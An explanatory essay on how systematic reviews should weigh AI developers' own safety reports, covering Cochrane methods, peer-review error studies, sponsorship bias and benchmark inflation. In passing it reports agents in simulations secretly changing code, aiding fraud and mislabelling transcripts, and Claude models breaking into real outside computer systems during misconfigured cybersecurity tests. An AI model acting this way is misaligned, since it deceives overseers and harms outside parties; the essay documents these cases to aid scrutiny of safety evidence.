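# Weighing AI Developers' Own Reports in Systematic Reviews of AI Safety Evidence

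## Developer reports and systematic reviews

Companies that build advanced AI models publish developer reports on the safety of those models, covering what a model can do, how it behaved in tests, and how well its safeguards held up. Most of these reports never appear in a scientific journal. Academic reviewers, scientific panels and regulators still use them, because on many questions nobody else has evidence. They must then decide how far to trust an author with a stake in the answer. Medicine has faced the same problem for decades, since drug manufacturers run many of the trials of their own drugs. Its main tool for weighing studies against one another is the systematic review.

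### How a systematic review works

A systematic review gathers every study that meets criteria fixed in advance and uses those studies to answer one specific question. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024) gives roughly this definition in the handbook of Cochrane, the organisation that pioneered the method in health research. The fixed criteria distinguish it from a narrative review, whose author picks studies as needed for the argument, as Cochrane explains in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* (2024).

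A systematic review starts with a question. In health reviews, the question usually has four parts, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. A question about AI can have the same parts. The population might be the chat models on sale in 2026, the intervention a filter that blocks requests about weapons, the comparison the same models without the filter, and the outcome the share of dangerous requests that a model answers.

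Reviewers then write a protocol, a plan for the whole review, and publish it before they examine the results. Otherwise, someone who already knows the studies may choose a question or criterion that suits the findings. Next, reviewers search for studies, and Cochrane requires that they not restrict the search by language or publication status. Whether a study becomes public often depends on its result, so searching only journals would carry that distortion, known as publication bias, into the review.

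At the selection stage, at least two people independently check each study against the criteria. The reviewers then use a tool named in the protocol to appraise each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design, conduct or reporting pushes its result away from the truth. In the synthesis, they combine the results, by calculation where the studies measured comparable things. Finally, they grade the certainty of the evidence, meaning their confidence that the combined estimate is close to the truth. Cochrane reviews use a scheme called GRADE for this.

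Synthesis by calculation needs two numbers from each study. The effect size is the measured size of a difference, and the standard error is the uncertainty of that measurement due to chance. In a training example from Cochrane (2022), 17 of 68 people had a headache after caffeine and 9 of 64 after decaf. The risks are 0.250 and 0.141, so the effect size, expressed as a difference, is 0.109, or about 11 extra headaches per 100 people. Its standard error is

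√(0.250 × 0.750 / 68 + 0.141 × 0.859 / 64) ≈ 0.068.

The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, runs from −0.02 to 0.24. It includes zero, so chance alone could account for the difference. The calculation would be the same for a model that answered 17 of 68 dangerous requests with its filter off and 9 of 64 with it on.

To pool several studies, reviewers take Cochrane's weighted average of the effect sizes. Each study's weight is commonly one divided by the square of its standard error, so a study with a standard error of 0.034 would count four times as much as the headache study. More data shrink the standard error but don't reduce bias. Cochrane explains that if a team repeated an imprecise study many times, the results would scatter around the truth, whereas a biased study would keep missing it in the same direction. Pooling ten developer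 reports that share a flaw therefore produces a narrow interval around the wrong figure.

### What developers publish

The most familiar developer report is the system card, which a company publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's abilities in coding, financial analysis and research. On safety, it covers tests of safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing and the model's behaviour when acting on its own, as well as an assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended. Most of the card consists of AI evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Their results depend heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. A low score on a test of dangerous skills can therefore mean that the model is safe or that the testers did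 not try hard enough to draw those skills out.

A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the current version of the company's safety policy, covers all of its models, including those only its staff use, and the security controls and filters around them. The company gives a verdict on each of four dangers: sabotage by a model, automated research that moves too fast to control, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and novel kinds of such weapons. The verdicts ranged from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment as a chain of numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Claude itself.

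A safety framework is a company's plan for managing risks as its models grow more capable, and it contains few or no results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Reviewers can treat a framework as good evidence of what a company promised, but it provides almost no evidence of how a model behaves.

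Developers also publish research and incident reports as blog posts. One, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, describes simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped with fraud and mislabelled transcripts. Two of its five authors worked at Anthropic and one at the UK's AI Security Institute, so a report cannot always be classed as either company work or outside work.

Developers also publish ordinary academic papers. Many appear as preprints, before or without peer review, and some later go through peer review at a machine learning conference. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, searched company websites and the preprint server arXiv for safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. The papers covered topics unevenly, so they are an incomplete record of what the companies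 know. Of the 80, 39% concerned better use of human feedback in training, 11% concerned the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and none dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

Apart from the conference papers, nearly all of this is grey literature, written evidence issued outside journals, books and other commercial or peer-reviewed publishing.

### Why reviewers cannot leave them out

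Some reviewers admit only peer-reviewed work. In AI safety, that policy does the most harm where only the developer holds the records. The public knows about Model 2, an Anthropic system apparently stronger than the company's best released model, because Anthropic described it in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that the company had no plan to release it. Outside laboratories cannot buy access to such a model to test it. Reviewers also depend on developers for information about internal safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* used the same report to describe a lapse in which Anthropic left those filters off in chats by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

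Logs of tests and training are another case. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. They later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Only someone with the company's logs could have produced these numbers or could use them to calculate a rate of such incidents.

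Journal studies can also fall behind new model releases. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 followed, and by 24 July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, was out too. An outside team that submitted a study of Opus 4.6 to a journal in the model's first month would have had about five months for review, revision and publication before the model was at least two versions out of date. A regulator could still use the study, but only with an argument that the newer model behaves like the older one. Anthropic makes this kind of argument in an appendix to the February risk report, about the continuity of Opus 4.6 with earlier models.

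Excluding grey literature also biases the remaining evidence. *Using Grey Literature in your Research*, a guide from Radboud University, gives the usual reason, which is that journals are less likely to publish studies that found no effect. It also warns that publication status is often a poor stand-in for quality, and recommends appraising every study directly. The guide acknowledges that grey literature is very hard to search, because it is poorly indexed, often lacks abstracts, and nobody can search the whole internet.

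Admitting only journal articles to a review amounts to deciding to wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### When the author profits from the conclusion

However, a developer earns money from the models it assesses. Anthropic concluded in the February risk report that its continued development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test". A company could hardly conclude the opposite without stopping its own business.

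Cochrane does not let commercial organisations with an interest in the outcome fund its reviews, and a person's employment or patents can bar them from the author team. These rules restrict who weighs the evidence, but reviewers may still include a manufacturer's trial if they appraise it. In a risk report, the same developer runs the tests, selects which to present, weighs them and states the conclusion. A careful reviewer can separate the evidence from the developer's judgement of it by appraising the measurements as studies and setting the conclusion aside as the opinion of an interested party.

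Developers' reports can be distorted in several ways. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the outcomes, tests or model versions that the company examined. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for or produced them, through any mechanism. Delaney and colleagues list reasons why companies keep safety research to themselves, some more defensible than others: publishing might help competitors or hostile governments, or staff did not want to make the effort to write a paper.

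The visible faults in a developer's report can be small, as in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the report's case that the risk from automated research was very low, which relied on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the survey alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

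The wording of a result can matter as much as the count. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty. That omission mattered because, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

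None of this proves an intent to mislead, and developers do publish findings that hurt them, such as the contractor chats. In September, Anthropic repeated in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. Such admissions deserve more credence than reassurances because they go against the developer's interest, but reviewers still cannot tell from them what the company did not disclose.

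### Four properties behind the word "peer-reviewed"

People who ask whether a document is peer-reviewed usually want to know four things: whether anyone besides the authors examined it (outside review), whether the authors and anyone they depend on have nothing to gain from the result (independence), whether readers can see the data and methods (transparency), and whether someone has repeated the work and obtained the same result (replication). A journal's peer review by itself secures only outside review.

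METR, an outside reviewer, examined the February risk report's section on automated research and published its criticisms. However, the developer still wrote the report, one appendix appeared only as a redacted heading, METR's reviewers relied partly on material that the public could not see, and no other team could repeat a survey of Anthropic's staff.

Outside assessments of AI developers vary in how independent they are. METR, which published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is funded by donations, though AI companies give it model access and computing credits. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. The assessment appeared on METR's blog rather than in a journal, and a second team would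 need the same privileged access to repeat it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. But when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

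The work of Delaney and colleagues supports the case for transparency. They posted their list of papers, their classification and their code online. When they found that a fault in the code had wrongly excluded some papers, they issued a corrected version, explained the fault and left the original available. They did this in a preprint, though no journal had reviewed it and no second team had repeated the study. They did not work for the companies they studied, but their openness did not depend on that, since a developer's employees could post the same files about their own papers.

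A developer can replicate its own findings entirely in-house. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents as the earlier searches and no others as severe. The company ran every search on its own logs and published the result on its own website. Repeating the search guards against mistakes in the earlier scans, such as the overlooked set of transcripts. It protects less against a shared blind spot, because Claude itself read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the large scan flagged.

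## What peer review detects and what it misses

The value of peer review depends on what outside readers notice. A journal editor asks a few experts, usually unpaid, to read a manuscript, list its faults and recommend whether to publish it. Machine learning conferences use a similar process, with large committees and fixed deadlines. Passing review means only that the reviewers found no fault they thought serious enough to block publication. Editors have tested how reliable reviewers are by planting errors in papers and by giving the same paper to two sets of reviewers.

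### Planted errors

Godlee (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found. Hiding a company's name from reviewers would therefore probably not help them find more mistakes in its paper.

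A decade later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Some had training between papers, which made little difference. Cochrane reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

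The reviewers did best on biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

Counts like these may make reviewers look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, described in a letter to *Times Higher Education* unknowingly reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for a BMJ test. Greenhalgh listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list on request. The journal never asked for one. A reviewer who had done the job well would therefore have scored three out of eight. But this explains low scores only among reviewers who wanted to reject the paper. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and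 whose advice could have put the paper into print, noticed even fewer errors.

### Two committees, one paper

Real submissions come with no answer key, but one can check whether their reviewers agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited an experiment they ran in 2014 as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with five times as many papers.

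| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Two committees that each accepted a share p of papers at random would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021, p was 0.227, which gives 35.1%. The actual committees disagreed less often, but the 882 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 27%.

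The 2021 results also show directly how much one acceptance reveals. Before anyone had read a paper, a committee had about a 23% chance of accepting it. If another committee had accepted it, the chance rose to 49%, and if another had rejected it, the chance fell to 15%. Acceptance is therefore informative, but a reader who compares an accepted paper with a rejected one and treats the first as sound and the second as unsound is relying mostly on chance. Selections for talks or other special prominence were even noisier. The two committees nominated 29 and 25 papers and agreed on only three.

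Much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing leniency, the shared part accounted for

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50,

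or half of the variation in scores. They also warned that agreement does not make a decision correct, since two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree and both be wrong.

Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Review scores had no significant correlation with later citations among 414 papers accepted in 2014, but higher scores went with more citations among 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced to other outlets. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so these results are only indirect evidence about how well reviewers detect errors.

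The 2021 experiment provides some evidence on whether reviewers catch errors. The organisers asked senior committee members about the 203 papers on which the two committees had split, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of their answers, they described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close prior work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, each for a flaw it considered fatal. The committees also agreed little on ethics, a subject closer to AI safety. One flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other 22, but they had only three in common.

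The review form helps explain the missed proofs. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and choosing any of the three lowest ratings meant stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details. A reviewer could therefore be "fairly confident" in a verdict without having carefully checked the paper's proofs.

### From preprint to journal article

Comparing a preprint with its published version can also show what peer review accomplishes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers posted thousands of preprints that journals later published, and several teams made this comparison.

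*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 preprints with their published versions, all from the first months of the pandemic. Four people independently marked every meaningful change between the two versions of each abstract. A main conclusion changed in a major way in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and in 7.2% of the others. Only one article contradicted its preprint. These papers went through review unusually fast, since journals had by then published only about 4% of the COVID-19 preprints in the study's full data set.

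Randomised trials changed less between preprint and publication. Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, compared 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs. In 81, the numbers agreed for every reported outcome. Nine had a minor change in an estimated effect, and none changed its overall conclusion. However, six articles left out an outcome that the preprint had included, and 14 added one. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier review of 74 trials that also found few important differences, but they also cite a study of 139 papers that found a changed conclusion in 24% of abstracts.

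*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that 65 of 119 trials changed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions between preprint and journal. The verdict on the treatment changed in only two trials. One went from negative to positive after the statistical method changed. In the other, the authors withdrew a positive preprint because of errors in their analysis and later published a negative result.

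These small differences could mean that the preprints were sound to begin with, or that reviewers missed their flaws. The planted-error experiments make it hard to rule out the second explanation. So do the trials that Davidson and colleagues compared. They had some concerns about bias in 80% of the 109 trials and rated only 12% as low risk, although all had passed review. By the time a reviewer sees a trial, the patients have been treated, and nobody can go back and randomise them properly. An AI evaluation that used too few prompts can't be fixed either if the company has since replaced the model.

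Comparing preprints with their published versions also leaves out the preprints that journals never published, where review may have been most useful. Bai and colleagues started with 152 preprints and found that journals published those at low risk of bias about three times as fast as those at high risk, after adjusting for sample size. This is the best evidence here that peer review filters out weak work, although researchers may also have been slower to submit weak trials.

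None of these results transfers directly to developer reports. Scientists wrote most of the preprints for journals and expected a hostile expert to read them. People who write a system card don't have to satisfy such a reader unless the company invites one.

### Data that reviewers never see

On 22 May 2020 the *Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19 patients. It used data that Surgisphere, a US company, had supposedly collected from hospitals around the world. The study raised safety concerns, and the World Health Organization (WHO) paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of a large trial, as reported in CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The WHO resumed recruitment after a monitoring board found no safety problem.

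By then, outside scientists had questioned the data. Surgisphere's founder was one of the paper's authors, and the other three arranged an independent review of the database. According to Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide*, Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts and an audit report, saying this would breach confidentiality agreements. The independent reviewers withdrew, and the three authors retracted the paper two weeks after it appeared.

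A second study had also used Surgisphere's data, and its authors asked the *New England Journal of Medicine* to retract it on the same day. None of its peer reviewers had seen the raw data, according to a Guardian report summarised in Medical Brief's *Grave medical journal failures force peer review rethink*. The epidemiology commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that reviewers rarely receive the data or code behind an analysis and would seldom have time to check them. Outsiders also needed patient-level data to expose the worst faults in trials of another drug, ivermectin.

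The Hospitalist reported that the *Lancet* journals responded by requiring more than one author to have accessed and verified the data. The rule would have helped with Surgisphere, where the data belonged to one author's company, but it helps less when all of a paper's authors work for the AI developer that holds the logs.

Like Surgisphere, an AI developer can cite confidentiality for not sharing evidence that nobody else has. Ordinary peer review would be unlikely to catch a developer that invented its data, though this doesn't suggest that developers do so. METR's assessments of Anthropic went further than a journal's review in this respect, because METR saw some of the private evidence.

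### Machine learning review since 2021

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. Growth alone need not make review worse, since Beygelzimer and colleagues found no clear change in disagreement after the first fivefold increase. But both NeurIPS experiments predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how reliable review is when some reviewers use chatbots.

Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, as entirely AI-written. GPTZero, which sells similar software, reported in January 2026 that about 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another such conference, contained invented citations. Both companies profit from concern about AI-written text. Readers can check GPTZero's finding by looking up the citations, but they have to take Pangram's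 classification largely on trust. An AI-written review isn't necessarily bad, and the BMJ experiments tested human reviewers, so they don't give an error rate for AI-written reviews.

Fifty papers is only about 1% of those accepted, and a false reference does not make a paper's results wrong. But a reviewer can catch a false reference with a single search, without any data from the authors. If several reviewers and an area chair all missed it, they probably did not check the references at all.

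In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer science section would accept surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It had been receiving large numbers of such papers, which are easy to produce with a language model. The rule does not cover ordinary research papers, so a company can still post a new experiment on arXiv without peer review, even though an independent researcher's survey of such experiments would need it.

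### How strong a signal it is

Peer review also has benefits that none of these experiments measured. Authors who expect critical readers may take more care from the start, which would improve the preprint as much as the published article. They also have to answer objections. NeurIPS authors in 2021 had a week to respond to their reviews, and the conference published the reviews of every accepted paper. A journal can also investigate and retract an article after publication, while a company's own report has no outside editor with that power.

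For errors, a simple calculation shows roughly how much a pass should count. Suppose that 20% of submitted papers contain a certain major flaw, that each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it, as in the BMJ experiments, and that the editor rejects every paper in which someone does. Suppose also that other reasons for rejection affect flawed and sound papers equally. If three reviewers work independently, they all miss the flaw with probability 0.7³, or 34%. The share of flawed papers among those that pass is then

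(0.20 × 0.34) / (0.20 × 0.34 + 0.80) ≈ 8%.

Reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, because some errors are obvious and others are hard for anyone to see. Passing review therefore lowers the risk that a paper is flawed from 20% to somewhere between 8%, if the three reviewers missed flaws independently, and 15%, if they always missed the same ones. The risk would be higher if editors let through some of the flaws that reviewers detected.

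The answer depends almost entirely on the 30% chance of detection. That chance may be higher for faults visible in the text, such as biased randomisation or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, which would make passing review stronger evidence that a paper is free of them. It is close to zero for fabricated data, omitted tests or an unrepresentative sample of logs, so the share of flawed papers stays near 20% however many people review them. A company's conference paper therefore deserves somewhat more trust than its blog post on whether the design can support the conclusion, but about the same trust on whether the company ran other tests and left them out.

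## How a developer's interests shape what it reports

A company can produce a flattering report without falsifying anything, because it makes many choices before it publishes a result. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff first choose a specific question. They might ask whether the model can explain published methods, or whether it can guide a novice through the laboratory work, which is harder to test and more worrying. They then pick a test, decide how many attempts, what tools and how much computing power the model gets, and choose which version to test, perhaps an early one or one with its safeguards on. Afterwards they decide which results to publish and how to word the conclusion. The company's interests can influence any of these choices, even though there may be a good reason for each.

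### Sponsorship in medical research

The best evidence that such choices have a cumulative effect comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reported the differences as risk ratios, meaning the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

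| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on benefits | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

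If half of the independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show whether sponsored studies differ from independent ones. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results on benefits and low for conclusions.

The most important finding for reviewers in Lundh and colleagues' work is that industry-sponsored studies looked no worse on the standard checks for risk of bias. They found no difference in how studies assigned patients to treatments, kept track of them or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks could not explain.

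Those checks mostly cover how well a team carried out the study it chose. A company that compares its drug with a weak rival can run a flawless trial and still get the answer it wanted. Similarly, an AI developer could use thousands of prompts and careful grading to study a question whose answer was unlikely to embarrass it.

Part of the pattern could be innocent, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to expect will work. But that would not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often. It also does not fit well with *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of studies on whether these cholesterol drugs are worth their price. Every company-sponsored study in it favoured the sponsor's statin, even against competing statins, yet rival manufacturers cannot all sell the best-value drug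 for the same patients.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

### The question

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five AI companies and six US universities published on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of all their generative AI papers dealt with risks from models in use, such as misinformation, persuasion, or errors in medicine and finance.

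The universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Outside researchers rarely have the usage logs that such work needs. The differences between topics are better evidence of commercial influence. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted about 2.3 university papers for every company paper overall. On misinformation, they counted 53 university papers and 8 company papers, a ratio of nearly seven to one. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, they counted 28 and 24. Paying customers notice inaccurate answers, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. The counts were based on keywords in titles and abstracts and left out system cards, so they may miss some of what companies have tested.

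Developers' own staff have also described these incentives. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often went ahead only if they supported sales or regulation required them. Another said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Companies evidently knew how to report these costs, since such reporting was fairly common until 2023 and then declined sharply.

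The same study scored reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven social topics, including bias and privacy. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators' reports averaged 2.64. The comparison overstates the gap because the researchers found the outside reports by searching for evaluations of those topics, while a developer's general release report scored zero on any topic it did not mention.

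### The test and the effort

Much of a release report consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that developers have dozens to choose from. They can also stop using one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company dropped a coding benchmark it had published in 2024 because models were increasingly likely to have been trained on its contents. The reason is plausible, and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, also labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Still, a company may notice a benchmark's flaws sooner when its own models score lower than it hoped.

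The effort put into running a benchmark can matter more than the choice of benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. With the standard harness it measured 63%, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Both measurements are correct. The higher one is relevant to someone worried about what a determined attacker could do with the model, but a customer with ordinary tools may never see that performance.

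OpenAI disclosed in a note that its scores were the highest achieved at any level of effort. It also changed several scores after first publishing the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it invents answers, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard math problems fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. Other changes helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes and normal noise, and Forlini quotes an outside benchmark specialist who found last-minute updates unsurprising. Still, a reviewer who copied the numbers on the first afternoon would have recorded a different gap between the two companies than one who copied them the next day.

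Comparisons with rivals are especially easy to bias, because a developer can tune the test for its own model and copy rivals' scores from other sources. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under one common setup in only eight of them.

### The model version and the published result

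Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if every test is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The organisers let some companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had 27 private versions on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate board for images. Google had ten, and Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories.

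To measure the effect, they secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' or laboratories' models could fit into the gap between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, which implies a standard error s of about 11 if the margins are 95% intervals. For N identical models with true score μ, the expected best score is roughly

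μ + c × s,

where c is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 22 points too high through luck alone.

Meta's versions presumably differed, so part of the gain from picking the best one would be real, provided that the company released that version. Singh and colleagues point out that the leaderboard did not guarantee this. Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's results by using an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

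A developer that tries ten versions of a safety filter against one set of attacks and reports only the best result will overstate the protection the filter provides. A reviewer cannot correct for this without knowing about the other nine. Reviewers of antidepressant research faced the same problem when manufacturers left trials unpublished.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much the version and the setup can matter. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics on which most rivals scored around 2%. The following April, Epoch AI, which created and runs the benchmark, measured about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times the standard error of the difference (roughly 3.7 percentage points, based on 180 problems in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch's).

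The change of problems might explain some of the difference, but the model had also changed. BusinessGhana reported that the ARC Prize Foundation called the public o3 "a different model" and said that every released version used less computing power than the earlier one the foundation had tested. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. So the December figure may have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, which customers could not buy.

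### The wording of the conclusion

A developer can also draw a stronger conclusion than its tests support. Türkoğlu found 28 reports that presented part of a model's design or training as new, and counted 73 such claims in them. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new part. Another 20 came with comparisons that changed other things at the same time, and 34 came with no comparison. Language models did the coding. An untested claim may still be true, but when a company credits a new training method for a model's better behaviour, a safety reviewer should check for a controlled comparison, since the company may also have changed the data and the model's size.

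### Developers' scores against independent ones

Despite these cases, developers' scores on well-known benchmarks mostly aren't inflated. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own measurements and found no significant differences. However, Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss an exaggeration of two points. Six of the seven scores reported by developers themselves were above Epoch's. The average excess was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if Epoch's errors were independent, which is weak evidence of inflation.

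A larger comparison from 2026, described in *How We Built This*, found a similar result. It matched developers' scores to independent scores for the same model and benchmark, and the developers' scores were about 0.2 points higher on average. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data. The comparison also could not detect whether a company had trained its model on a benchmark's questions, because that would inflate both scores equally.

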